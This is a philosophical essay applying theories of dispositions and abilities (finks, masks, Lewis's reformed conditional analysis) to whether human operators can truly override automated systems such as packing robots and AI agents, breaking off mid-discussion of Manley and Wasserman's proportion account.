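# Finks, masks and human overrides: whether an operator can intervene when intervention is needed

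## What it means to say that an operator can override a machine

A human override is an operator's act of stopping, correcting or taking over from an automated system. A factory worker overrides a robot by hitting its stop button, and a pilot overrides an autopilot by taking the controls. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recounts decades of research on such arrangements in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Lawmakers now rely on them too, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These arrangements depend on the operator being able to intervene. Philosophers who study dispositions and abilities have found it surprisingly hard to say exactly what it means for a thing or a person to be able to do something it is not doing, and several of their puzzles apply to overrides.

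Suppose a supervisor watches a packing robot. Her console has a working stop button, which she has never pressed in four years. Everyone on the site would agree that she can stop the robot, but no event in those four years makes this true, since the robot has never stopped at her command.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a person whose approval a process needs before it can produce anything to a gate, and a person who can redirect the process from outside to a switch. The supervisor is a switch, because the robot packs boxes whether or not she does anything. On a day when she watches without pressing the button, she makes no causal difference to any box. Baum and Laux argue that her watching still matters because it alters the output's "modal profile": if a box had been defective, she would have prevented it.

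The operator's contribution on a quiet day is therefore largely that an override would have worked if she had tried it. If a cable behind the panel has come loose, the override would have failed, but the day goes by exactly as before. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call controls that only seem to give influence "pseudo-options", and a malfunctioning stop button is one of their examples. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. An operator's override capacity is whatever makes it true that she can override a given system, and the term helps to distinguish a real override from an illusory one. A situation of need is one in which she ought to override.

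### The glass on the shelf

A drinking glass raises the same puzzle in a simpler form than a human operator does. The glass is fragile even if nobody ever hits it. Fragility is a disposition, a property of responding in a certain way to a certain stimulus, and a thing can have a disposition without showing it. For the glass, the stimulus is a blow, and the response, called the manifestation, is breaking.

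Everyday words for dispositions are vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that it is hard to say whether splintering, or the collapse of a house of cards, counts as a manifestation of fragility, and whether twisting and shaking count as stimuli for it. Philosophers therefore prefer to name the stimulus and the response explicitly, as in "the disposition to break in response to a blow". "She can override the robot" is at least as vague as "fragile". It might mean that she can cut the power, correct one movement or drive the arm by hand, and it doesn't specify how quickly the robot must respond. Nobody can check the claim until these details are specified.

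The glass would break if struck, presumably because of its microstructure. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) calls a property that would join with the striking to cause the breaking a causal basis. Different fragile things can have different causal bases. The causal basis of the robot's disposition to halt might be an intact cable, a relay and a brake on the arm. An engineer can inspect all of these without stopping the line, which is one good reason to believe that a stop button would work even if nobody has pressed it.

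But what makes a property the basis of this disposition and not of some other? The natural answer brings in what would happen if the stimulus came along, and the simplest theory of dispositions consists of that answer and nothing else. Philosophers call it the simple conditional analysis:

> A thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s at t.

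Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it. A parallel analysis exists for abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) treats as powers that relate an agent to an action. Here trying takes the place of the stimulus:

> A person S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

This version developed in the debate over free will. In 1748, David Hume described liberty as a power of acting or not acting according to what the will determines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) describes how philosophers in the middle of the twentieth century argued over whether "she could have done otherwise" just means that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. If the two are equivalent, a person might have been able to act differently even if the past and the laws of nature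 fix every event.

The supervisor's case satisfies both analyses, because the robot would halt if someone pressed the button, and she would press it if she tried. The analyses also suggest an obvious test: having her press the button to see whether the robot halts.

On the account that Robert Stalnaker and Lewis developed, we judge a "would" conditional of this kind by considering the situation that contains the stimulus and otherwise resembles the actual one as closely as possible. If today is a quiet Tuesday, the closest situation in which the operator presses the button is also a quiet Tuesday. If the robot's controller has also failed and its arm is swinging towards a colleague when she presses the button, that situation is further from the actual one, and different things may follow. Lewis calls this feature of conditionals "variable strictness", and uses it to explain how a glass can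 have a property that would make it break and still survive a blow. Lewis did not draw this conclusion about overrides, but it follows that "the robot would stop if she pressed the button" can be true while "the robot would stop if she pressed the button in an emergency" is false. A successful test on a quiet Tuesday supports the first statement, but safety depends on the second.

The simple conditional analysis also faces direct counterexamples. Lewis thought that C. B. Martin had decisively refuted it with finks, which remove a disposition when its stimulus arrives. Masks are a different problem, because they leave the disposition's causal basis in place but stop it from showing. The version for abilities also has trouble with people who would succeed if they tried but cannot try. Lewis still kept the analysis as a rough generalisation, since most fragile things do break when something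 hits them. Most stop buttons also work when someone presses them, but that is limited reassurance about a safety device, because the exceptions may cluster in the situations it was installed to handle.

### Having the skill and having the chance

The word "can" has more than one meaning, and the differences matter for the supervisor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the main difference with two tennis players. One stands at the service line with a ball and a racquet, and nothing prevents her from serving. The other has the same training and has served many times, but she is miles from a court and has no racquet. Both have the general ability to serve, which a person keeps across a range of circumstances, whether or not her present ones allow her to use it. Only the player on the court has the specific ability, which requires the means and opportunity to serve here and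 now.

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin draws a different line, between narrow and wide abilities. Randolph Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act* describes the view, which comes from her 2013 book. A narrow ability is "what it takes" to do something: the skill or know-how, and the psychological and physical capacity to use it. A wide ability is a narrow ability in friendly surroundings. A guitarist lacks the wide ability to play if the only guitar is in a locked closet, or if a "guitar bully" will tackle anyone who reaches for it. Narrow abilities depend on the person alone, so Vihvelin holds that two people who are alike in every internal respect and subject to the same laws of nature must have exactly the same narrow abilities.

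The distinction between narrow and wide abilities differs from the one between general and specific abilities, because a person can keep a general ability while losing the narrow one. On Vihvelin's account, a pianist under anaesthetic keeps her general ability to play because she has not forgotten how. She has lost the narrow ability, because an unconscious person does not have what it takes to play. Likewise, an operator who has fallen asleep at her console has lost the narrow ability to override the machine, although her training and the button are intact.

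Vihvelin's duplicates are useful for thinking about overrides, although she did not have overrides in mind. Two physically identical supervisors might sit at consoles that look the same, one with a sound cable and the other with a broken one. Both have the same narrow ability to stop a robot, but only the supervisor with the sound cable has the wide ability, and examining the two women could not reveal which one that is. Override capacity therefore cannot be a property of the operator alone. The case of the sleeping operator shows that it cannot be a property of the machine alone either, so it belongs to the two together. Lewis allows for dispositions of this sort. In his example, a yellow disc would cause a sensation of yellow in him if the two came together, and one may credit the disposition to him, to the disc or to the system they form.

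An operator's licence establishes at most that she had a general ability on the day of the test, and even this needs qualifying. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, argues that every general ability has a set of "definitional circumstances" against which people assess it. Saying that Dina can drive is a weaker claim than saying that she can drive on narrow, icy roads in high winds. Dan, a nervous learner, can perhaps drive only on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic. That is still an ability, and it would be useful to a friend with boxes to move on a fine Sunday, but it would be a poor guide to how he handles a blizzard.

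So a licensed and well-trained operator can lack the specific ability to override in more than one way. Suppose she passed her test by handling a single simulated fault, with two minutes' warning and an examiner at her side. In a real emergency, the control may be dead, so that she has the skill but no opportunity to use it. Or the control may work but five faults occur at once, and her ability may never have extended to that, much as Dan's never extended to snow. A better console might fix the first problem but not the second, which calls for different training or a different job.

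Kittle also quotes a narrator who steers for an empty lane to avoid a collision but does not have time to complete the manoeuvre. This does not show that the narrator is unable to drive. Similarly, an operator who failed to intervene in an accident may still have had the general ability to do so, but having that ability does not mean she could have prevented the accident.

Whether an operator can override a machine is largely a question of specific ability, because an override is meant to protect people, and the colleague in the path of the arm gets no protection from a skill that the supervisor could have used on some other day. General ability matters when an employer decides whom to hire and train. Philosophers debate a similar question about free will. Several of them, including Vihvelin, model abilities on dispositions, and a disposition can survive an obstacle that would stop it from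 showing. Clarke objected in 2009, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that this leaves out something we care about. He argued that if something would prevent me from acting if I tried, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then it is not up to me whether I exercise my capacity. Defenders of the dispositional view can answer that the agent still has the general ability, which is what their theory was about. Both sides may be right about free will.

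The specific ability should not require success every time, though. A good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt, and it would be odd to say that she was unable to make it. Romy Jaster's 2020 account of abilities allows for such failures. In simplified form, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations where she intends to do the thing. For an override, the relevant situations are presumably those where intervention is needed. How large the proportion must be depends on what happens when the override fails, and no theory of ability can determine it.

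Research on oversight has reached a similar view by considering practice. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective only if she has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of her situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. The knowledge condition has no close counterpart in the tennis example. A player about to serve knows that it is time to serve, whereas a supervisor has to discover that intervention is needed, often from a display that looks much as it did a minute ago. It can therefore be true that she would stop the machine if she tried, even when she has no idea that she should try.

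### What can defeat the attempt

A lockout is a design feature that disables a control under set conditions, so an operator may press a button that worked an hour earlier and find that it does nothing. A machine can also act before she is able to intervene, as with a car's automatic emergency braking, which Baum and Laux judge too fast for real-time human correction. Even when the control works and she has enough time in theory, she may be too busy to notice the problem and choose a response.

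AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own, make both speed and workload a problem for the operator. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Reviewing each action would lose her the benefit of delegating, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she may see harm after it has happened. They propose that she also set rules in advance, including conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her. This would reduce the number of decisions she has to make, but she must still be able to act on the ones that come back.

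A lockout and an overloaded operator both resemble the philosophers' cases, in which something interferes between a stimulus and its usual response. But Martin wrote about electrical wires, Lewis about glasses, and Vihvelin and Clarke about free will. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) applies finks to identifying systems, which is closer to engineering but still a different subject. No published work appears to use "fink" and "mask" for human overrides, so this use extends the terms and needs testing against real systems and accidents.

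An operator's ability to override a machine may not fit neatly into an account of dispositions such as fragility. Lewis took dispositions to depend only on a thing's internal nature and perhaps the laws of nature, but an operator's ability to override also depends on cables, software and other people in the room. The operator must also notice that intervention is needed, while a glass can break without any such awareness. Timing matters too, because a stop command that takes effect a second too late may prevent nothing, whereas a glass that takes a second longer to crack has still shown its fragility.

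## A wire that goes dead when touched: finks and lockouts

The best-known counterexample to the simple conditional analysis involves an electrical wire. C. B. Martin published it in 1994, after it had circulated among philosophers for years. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, and dead otherwise. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, that detects exactly when a conductor touches the wire. In the passage Hájek quotes in *Minkish dispositions*, the wire is dead, and the machine makes it live only while the contact lasts.

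The machine can also run on a reverse cycle, in which the wire starts out live and the machine makes it dead as soon as anything touches it. Anyone who grabbed the wire would be safe, but the wire is live until then. On the simple conditional analysis, the wire is live only if it would conduct electricity when a conductor touched it. With the machine attached it would not, so the analysis wrongly implies that the wire is dead. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish when its stimulus arrived. One finkish disposition is enough to refute the analysis, which was meant to cover every disposition.

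A defender of the analysis can reply that Martin misdescribed the case. Perhaps a thing that would lose a "disposition" on contact never had it, because its tendency to change is part of what it is like. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis answers with a story in which the tendency belongs to someone else. A sorcerer takes a liking to a fragile glass. He does nothing to it but watch, resolved that if anything strikes it, he will cast a spell that toughens it quickly enough to stop it breaking. An unprotected glass from the same production line matches it in every internal respect.

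The unprotected glass is plainly fragile. Lewis assumes that two things with the same intrinsic properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions, so the sorcerer's glass must be fragile too. It also has no disposition to toughen under a blow, since its unprotected duplicate has none; the disposition to protect the glass belongs to the sorcerer. But the sorcerer's glass would survive a blow, so the simple analysis implies that it is not fragile. Lewis grants the analysis some plausibility, but he finds his assumption about duplicates clearly more plausible.

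### How fast the disposition has to go

Lewis also considers an objection about timing. If the glass loses its fragility a little after it is struck, then for a moment it is both fragile and struck, and it ought to break, as the simple analysis predicts. If it loses its fragility at the instant it is struck, the example depends on a cause that acts instantaneously, as Martin supposed his machine does. Causes don't normally work like that, and a defender of the analysis may fairly say that nobody's intuitions about such a strange case are worth much.

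One way round the objection is to suppose that the disposition disappears before the stimulus arrives. An earlier event, a precursor, would cause both the blow and the loss of fragility. Lewis thinks the defender has a good answer to this too. When we ask what would happen if something struck the glass now, we normally keep the past as it was and add only the blow. The precursor did not actually occur, so we leave it out, and the imagined glass is still fragile and breaks. Including the precursor would mean reasoning from the blow back to whatever must have led up to it. Philosophers call this backtracking, and the defender can insist that it has no place in the analysis of dispositions.

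Lewis's own solution relies on the fact that many dispositions take time to produce a response. Charge builds up, tiny cracks spread, or an irritable man grows more annoyed, and the response comes only when the process is complete. If the disposition goes away partway through, the process stops and the response never comes. This requires neither instantaneous causation nor backtracking. The disposition to begin the process is not finkish, since the process does begin.

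Lewis then revises Martin's example to match. The machine has to react quickly but not instantaneously, and the response is now a current strong and sustained enough to electrocute someone, rather than any current at all. Lewis remarks that the reverse-cycle electro-fink could then simply be a sensitive, fast-acting circuit-breaker. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* adds another fink that is ordinary safety equipment, a heat detector in a fireplace that sets off a sprinkler if the fire gets hot enough to threaten the house. The heat would eventually burn the house down, but it triggers the sprinkler first, which puts out the fire.

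A lockout can work like the circuit-breaker, except that it interrupts the rescue. Suppose the packing robot's brake engages only after receiving the stop signal for half a second, but pressing the button also trips a relay that cuts the circuit after a tenth of a second. The braking process starts but doesn't finish, so the arm keeps moving, though a lamp on the console may light up to acknowledge the command. A maintenance check that looked only for the lamp would pass this button every time.

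Other lockouts resemble the precursor that Lewis set aside. A controller might disable the console whenever the arm exceeds a certain speed, perhaps because its designers worried about someone halting a heavy load in mid-swing. If the arm runs away, the speed that makes the supervisor reach for the button has already disabled it. The defender's answer still saves the simple analysis when the arm is moving at normal speed, since the robot would stop if she pressed the button then, but it doesn't help a colleague standing next to the runaway arm.

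Backtracking is harder to do without in a safety assessment than in a theory of fragility, where it may well be out of place because it hardly matters why something struck the glass. Supervisors usually press a stop button because something has gone wrong, so an engineer has to work out what would probably have happened before the press and what else the same event would have done to the machine. If the stimulus is taken to be the whole emergency, including the runaway arm, the speed lockout counts as a fink because it removes the disposition as the stimulus arrives. It doesn't count as one if the stimulus is just the press, because the disposition has gone by then.

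### Lewis's repaired analysis

Martin drew a radical conclusion from his examples: that dispositions cannot be reduced to anything else, because every property has a dispositional side along with a qualitative one. Lewis suspected that this was an overreaction and tried to repair the conditional analysis instead. His starting point is that a fragile thing is a thing with a causal basis for fragility, and that a finkish disposition is one whose basis would disappear. The analysis then has to explain what makes a property a causal basis. In slightly simplified wording, it runs:

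> A thing x is disposed at time t to respond to s with r if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t and, for some later time t′, if s happened to x at t and x kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be the complete cause of r, so far as x's intrinsic properties are concerned.

Each clause addresses a particular difficulty. B has to be intrinsic because Lewis wants duplicates to share their dispositions. The requirement that x keep B until t′ deals with finks. If something struck the sorcerer's glass and the glass kept its brittle microstructure for long enough, it would break, so it is fragile. The time t′ can be as late as the process requires.

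B must also cause the response, because otherwise almost any property would qualify. Suppose a tough glass would turn brittle when struck and then break. It would keep its colour throughout, but its colour plays no part in the breaking and so cannot make the glass fragile before the blow. Lewis also rules out contrived properties such as being either unstruck or broken, which are connected with breaking by logic, not causation.

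The demand for a complete cause answers a problem that Lewis credits to Martin. Suppose a glass needs two properties to break, and it has only one but would gain the other if struck. The property it already has would then be part of the cause of its breaking, yet the glass does not seem fragile before it gains the second. Lewis therefore requires B to be everything that the glass itself contributes to the cause.

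Lewis calls the result "an unlovely mouthful", but it can't be shortened to say that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck provided that its intrinsic character did not change. A glass whose intrinsic character did not change at all could not bend, compress or vibrate, so it would not break. The analysis has to hold fixed only the property that would cause the glass to break when struck, and let everything else change.

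Lewis's analysis applies easily to the stop button with the relay, though he did not discuss stop buttons. Let x be the console and the robot together, treating the relay for now as a separate attachment. The stimulus is the press of the button and the response is the halt. B is the property of having a closed circuit and a sound brake, and the machine has B now. Let t′ be half a second after the press. If the supervisor pressed the button and the circuit stayed closed until t′, the press and B would together halt the robot, with no further contribution from the machine. The machine is therefore disposed to halt when someone presses the button, although no press will halt it while the relay is in place.

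This verdict does little to help a safety engineer decide whether people may work beside the robot, because it depends on the circuit staying closed, which it will not. The verdict might even mislead her, because an inspection would find the cable and the brake in perfect order. Besides inspecting them, she has to look for anything that would alter them once someone presses the button.

The verdict is more useful for repairs. Suppose a neighbouring robot also fails to stop, because its cable has snapped. Both machines fail the same test, but on Lewis's analysis only the one with the relay is disposed to halt, because the other has no suitable property to retain. A technician who knew this would remove the relay from the first and replace the cable in the second.

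The simple analysis that Lewis rejected comes closer to what the engineer needs when deciding whether anyone may stand near the robot, and it still has defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Choi and Gundersen deny that finks refute it. On their view, a wire attached to a reverse-cycle electro-fink is not disposed to conduct when touched, but only disposed to conduct when touched in the absence of a fink. Similarly, the robot is disposed to halt when someone presses the button and there is no relay. That is true, but it would not lead anyone to rely on the button today. If Choi and Gundersen are right, though, connecting an electro-fink to a wire can change whether the wire is live without changing the wire itself. Lewis's principle about duplicates rules this out, and that principle bears directly on whose capacity an override is.

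### The operator, the machine or both

Lewis supports his principle with the example of Willie, a weak pacifist whose big brother is strong and would hurt anyone who troubled him. This makes Willie dangerous to mess with, but Lewis doesn't want to credit him with a disposition to hurt people. The disposition belongs to the brother, because its causal basis lies in the brother's intrinsic properties. Having such a brother is only an extrinsic property of Willie's, meaning that it depends on something outside him.

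Some supervisors are in Willie's position. Suppose a supervisor's own button is dead, but a colleague in the control room watches her through a window and will cut the power if she waves. People might reasonably say that she can stop the robot. On Lewis's view, though, most of what makes this true lies in the colleague and the power switch rather than in her, so she can no longer stop the robot if the colleague leaves the room.

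Lewis accepts that his principle could lead to surprises. If negative charge turned out to depend on the state of a surrounding ether, electrons would not be disposed to repel one another. Other philosophers think there are plainer counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts one from Sydney Shoemaker. If he replaced the lock on his front door with a different kind, his key would no longer be disposed to open the door, although the key itself would not have changed. George Molnar responds that the key's only relevant disposition is to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this disposition whatever lock is on the door.

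Jennifer McKitrick argues that this response fails and that many dispositions are extrinsic. Her examples include visibility, weight and vulnerability. A city may become less vulnerable when its defenders put up a missile shield somewhere else, even though its streets and buildings stay the same. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, finds her examples compelling, but Seungbae Park disputes both her definition of an extrinsic disposition and her six examples.

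An operator's power to stop a particular machine is much like a key's power to open a particular door. An overnight software update or a broken cable can take it away. A follower of Molnar could say that the operator still has the power to stop robots of a certain type, and that this robot is no longer of that type. That would be correct, and it might matter to a future employer who uses such robots, but it would not help her stop this one.

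We might keep Lewis's principle by attributing the capacity to the operator and the machine as a pair, as he allows for his yellow disc and its observer. The software and cables are then part of what has the capacity, so the update is an intrinsic change to the pair. But it is hard to decide what the pair includes, as Handfield and Bird show with a nuclear example. A pile of uranium above critical mass is disposed to melt down. Boron rods hang above it, and a fail-safe mechanism will drop them into the pile if radiation rises too far. The uranium by itself keeps its disposition to melt down. The uranium and raised rods together also have this disposition, but finkishly, because the mechanism outside them would lower the rods in time to prevent a meltdown. The uranium, rods and mechanism together have no such disposition, provided that the mechanism works.

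The same pattern holds for the stop button. If the relay is a separate device that a contractor added, then the supervisor, console and robot together have a finkish capacity to bring about a halt. If the relay is part of the machine, Handfield and Bird's reasoning implies that they have no such capacity. Yet the hardware is the same under both descriptions, and so is the result of pressing the button. An assurance that "the system can be stopped" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which parts belong to the system. A manufacturer who tested the robot before the contractor added the relay could give that assurance in good faith.

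### A lockout inside the machine

Most real lockouts are part of the machine's own design, and philosophers disagree about whether a thing can have a disposition and also contain a fink for it, known as an intrinsic fink. Lewis thought it could. On his analysis, a glass might have one property that would make it break when struck and another that would remove the first before the glass broke. The glass would then be disposed to break and also disposed not to break, though only the disposition to break would be finkish. By this reasoning, a robot with a built-in relay is disposed to halt when someone presses the button and also disposed not to halt.

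Handfield and Bird doubt that this is coherent, and add that even if it were, it would leave an awkward choice. In their arithmetic example, a man who makes slips is disposed to give both the right answer to a sum and a wrong one, so something has to explain why only the right answer reveals the rule he is following. They call this the privileging problem. It also arises for the robot, because anyone who says the supervisor can stop it on the ground that it is disposed to halt must explain why that disposition should count for more than the opposite one, which is the only one she will ever see in action.

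Handfield and Bird think that an object with an intrinsic fink lacks the disposition the fink was supposed to remove. They change Lewis's story so that the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, giving it a property of its own that would alter its structure under a blow. They find it plausible that this glass is not fragile. Handfield describes an unarmoured soldier who, under a similar enchantment, would grow scales before any blow could land, and concludes that the soldier is no longer vulnerable. He explains that calling a thing fragile is a judgement about its whole intrinsic state, so anything added to that state can change the judgement.

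Handfield also reports two tests that Choi thinks guide our judgements. One is whether the thing would respond if the stimulus came. The other is whether some duplicate of it, under the same laws, clearly has the disposition. The sorcerer's original glass fails the first test but passes the second, because it has an unprotected duplicate. The enchanted glass fails both, because every duplicate of it carries the same enchantment. A robot with a built-in lockout also fails both, because every robot from the same production line has the lockout. Choi and Handfield did not write about lockouts, but their view implies that such a robot lacks the disposition to halt, and that an operator who relied on it would lack the capacity to override.

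Randolph Clarke, by contrast, accepts intrinsic finks. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) recounts Clarke's example of a strong man who acquires a property that saps his strength, but only when he touches a heavy object. Clarke thinks the man is still strong until he touches one, because he has the same muscles as other strong people. An intrinsic fink also plays the same causal role as an extrinsic one, so it seems arbitrary to accept only the extrinsic kind. Choi objects that the same reasoning would make aluminium disposed to rust, which he finds absurd. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals rust, and it doesn't rust only because it forms a protective skin of oxide. The oxide is strictly a mask, not a fink, but philosophers who accept intrinsic finks generally accept intrinsic masks for the same reasons.

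In *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, Tugby (2016) offers a way to accept the strong man without the rusting aluminium. He imagines a robot called Batfink that carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it, and a modulator inside it that disconnects the battery at the first touch. Tugby borrows Lauren Ashwell's observation that the modulator seems necessary. If Batfink had no disposition to electrocute people, it is hard to see why it would need a device to stop it. An opponent can answer that Batfink would gain the disposition if someone took the modulator out. Tugby replies that removing the modulator only leaves a gap, and he does not believe that a gap can give a thing a new power to kill, so the disposition must have been there already.

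From this he draws a test with two conditions. The thing must have a part that we would ordinarily think gives it the disposition, and it must be possible to remove the supposed fink without making any other positive change to the thing. Batfink meets both conditions. Aluminium does not meet the second, because anything that failed to form the oxide would have to be a different substance. The test relies on the claim that absences cannot ground dispositions, which some philosophers would reject. Lewis, for example, held that negative properties can make a causal difference.

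Tugby's test separates lockouts that might otherwise look alike. If the relay sits in a socket and a technician can pull it out without touching anything else, the robot has the disposition to halt, and the relay finks it. Ashwell's observation supports this, because nobody would install a lockout against a button that could not stop the machine. If the lockout is instead a few lines in the program that carries the stop command, and removing them would require rewriting the command itself, Tugby's second condition is in doubt, and the test gives no reason to say that the disposition is present. For an engineer, the practical difference is whether restoring the override would mean removing a part or designing a new one.

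Even philosophers who deny intrinsic finks may allow for temporary ones. Handfield and Bird discuss Michael Fara's example of a person who gets a stomach-ache from lemons but has just drunk some milk. Fara thinks the person is still disposed to get the stomach-ache, whereas an operation on the digestive tract would remove the disposition for good. Handfield and Bird are not sure they agree, but they are willing to limit their claim to relatively permanent finks. A robot whose stop button is inactive for the first two minutes after start-up might then keep its disposition to halt during those minutes, but the button would still do nothing for someone whose sleeve caught in its arm after ninety seconds.

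Kittle's proposal fits such cases better, because he defines dispositions, like abilities, partly by their circumstances. A metal rod can be disposed to break when dropped in a laboratory at 10 to 20 kelvin without being disposed to break when dropped in a kitchen. Dispositions also differ in how reliably the response has to follow the stimulus. An irascible man, for example, need not lose his temper every time someone provokes him. Kittle suggests that it is absurd to credit a thing with two opposed dispositions only if both are highly reliable and the circumstances of one are the same as, or fall within, those of the other.

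By this standard, the robot whose relay trips at every press does not have a reliable disposition to halt, because it reliably fails to halt when the button is pressed. The robot with the speed lockout can be disposed to halt if someone presses the button while the arm is moving slowly, but not while it is moving fast. A safety manual could include both statements, and an operator who read them would know when to expect the button to work. Choi (2017), in *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, argues that Kittle's attempt fails and that there is no prospect of a principled line between possible and impossible intrinsic finks. Choi (2019), in *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks*, still described the debate as ongoing.

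The operator does not have to wait for these philosophers to settle their dispute. They can all agree on what the robot would do if she pressed the button, and they disagree only about how to describe the robot beforehand. Her override capacity depends on what she can do with the machine as it is, lockout included, so a button that cuts its own circuit does not give her that capacity. Clarke and Tugby do suggest that it might be easy to restore.

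## A packed glass and a poison with its antidote: masks and workload

An override can also fail when nothing cuts the circuit. Mark Johnston, in *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992), described a fragile glass cup that a packing company wants to protect. When such a cup is knocked hard, a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many more bonds break and it shatters. The company finds a support that fits inside the cup and keeps it from deforming, so the cup would survive the knock. The support doesn't change the glass, and Johnston concludes that the cup is still fragile and the packing only masks its fragility.

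Johnston needed the example for a theory of colour. He imagined a transparent object with a green surface whose interior gives off orange light so bright that the surface almost never looks green. The surface still reflects light as some other green surfaces do, so he counts it as green. In both cases, something outside the cup or the surface causes a result that is incompatible with the usual one.

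In 1998 Alexander Bird added a related kind of case, the antidote. A person who swallows poison and takes the antidote in time survives, though the poison is as poisonous as ever. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* quotes Bird's definition, on which an antidote breaks the causal chain that leads to the response. One example is a device that absorbs the shock waves in a glass after something has struck it. Packing has to be in place before the blow, whereas an antidote can arrive afterwards if the process has not finished.

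Both cases cause trouble for Lewis's reformed analysis, which defines a disposition by what a thing would do if it kept its causal basis for long enough after the stimulus. This handles the sorcerer, whose spell works by changing the glass, but not the packing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the packed glass would keep its whole molecular structure after a blow and still not break, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is not disposed to break.

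The packing robot's stop button could have an antidote too. Suppose the brake needs half a second to stop the arm, and a separate scheduling program sends a resume command whenever the arm slows. The supervisor presses the button and the brake begins to engage, but the resume command releases it before the arm has stopped. A technician who examined the button, the cable and the brake would find nothing to repair, because the fault is in the scheduling program, which nobody thinks of as part of the robot.

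The reverse can also happen. Johnston imagines a gold chalice that is not fragile, and an angel who finds it so garish that he has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it. The chalice mimics fragility. Similarly, a broken stop button could mimic a working one during an inspection if a cautious technician cut the power at the mains whenever he saw someone press it.

### Two ways of keeping the books

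Lewis knew about masks and did not think they refuted his analysis. In *Finkish Dispositions* he suggested that the rough definition of a poison as a substance disposed to cause death if ingested needs correcting to "if ingested without its antidote". Someone who prefers to talk about masks can keep the rough definition and add that antidotes mask the disposition. Lewis suspected that the two approaches might differ only in their "styles of book-keeping". He slightly preferred his own, because even people who talk about masks will want to say that the poison also has the more complicated disposition.

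Few philosophers have accepted this. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, reports that almost everyone else who thinks finks are a problem for conditional analyses thinks masks are too. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a tension in Lewis's position. His reply allows one to deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. But an unpacked duplicate of it plainly has that disposition, and Lewis had argued against the simple analysis by insisting that duplicates have the same dispositions.

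Gus Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, repeats Stephen Mumford's point that infinitely many things can mask a disposition, so nobody could list all the exceptions. Turyn adds that people ordinarily describe a glass as disposed to break if dropped in a kitchen, without first finding out whether it is in bubble wrap.

For overrides, though, Lewis's style has the advantage of making the exception easier to see. "The supervisor can stop the robot, although other work may mask this" and "the supervisor can stop the robot when nothing else needs her attention" fit the same facts, but the second gives the exception as an explicit condition, so a reader can ask how often it applies. In an emergency, several things often need attention at once, so the exception might cover most of the situations in which anyone would need to stop the robot.

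Schlosser argues that when we call a glass fragile, we assume that a blow affects the outcome only by acting together with the causal basis of its fragility. If a sorcerer would coat the glass as soon as something struck it, the blow also affects the outcome through the sorcerer. Schlosser revises the analysis to set aside such second routes. A factory accident can have one too, because the fault that calls for an override may also set off thirty alarms. Ignoring the alarms is reasonable when judging whether the supervisor has the skill to stop the robot, but it would be a serious mistake when deciding whether her colleagues are safe.

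### Glasses that might survive

Alan Hájek thinks none of these contrivances is necessary. In *Minkish dispositions*, he calls a disposition minkish if the thing that has it might not show it when the stimulus comes, and he believes his own wine glass has such a disposition.

He describes two ordinary ways this can happen without a sorcerer or packing. A glass may have a 90% chance of breaking when struck. It is fragile, but it is not true that it would break if struck, because it might survive. Or a glass may have a small strong spot, where it would survive a blow, and break if struck anywhere else. That glass is also fragile, and it too might survive being struck.

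Lewis's reformed analysis faces the same problem. Suppose someone strikes the first glass and by luck it survives, with its structure unchanged throughout. The analysis requires a property of the glass that joined with the blow to cause a breaking, but there was no such property because the glass did not break.

Hájek argues that the analysis can't be repaired by saying that a fragile thing would *probably* break, because this fails for the glass with the spot of strength. The glass's chance of breaking is close to 1 if something strikes it almost anywhere, but close to 0 if the blow lands on the spot. Since the blow might land there, it is not true that the chance of breaking would be high if something struck the glass.

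The difference between the two glasses matters for overrides, although Hájek doesn't discuss them. Two supervisors might each fail to stop the robot about 28 times in 1,000. One fails at random, just as the chancy glass survives at random. The other's failures include most of the emergencies, so she resembles the glass with the spot of strength. A record of only their totals would make them look equally reliable.

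### A suitable proportion

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed an account that allows for exceptions from the start. Their *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) argues that conditional analyses face five problems besides finks and masks, the first of which is the Achilles' heel. They imagine a sturdy concrete block that would break only if it landed on one particular corner, at a precise angle and with a precise force. The block is not fragile, so breaking in one kind of fall is not enough for fragility. A delicate crystal glass might survive one precise kind of fall and still be fragile, so a fragile object need not break in every kind.

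Barbara Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, sets out their alternative, which comes to this:

> A thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r in a suitable proportion of the specific cases in which s occurs.

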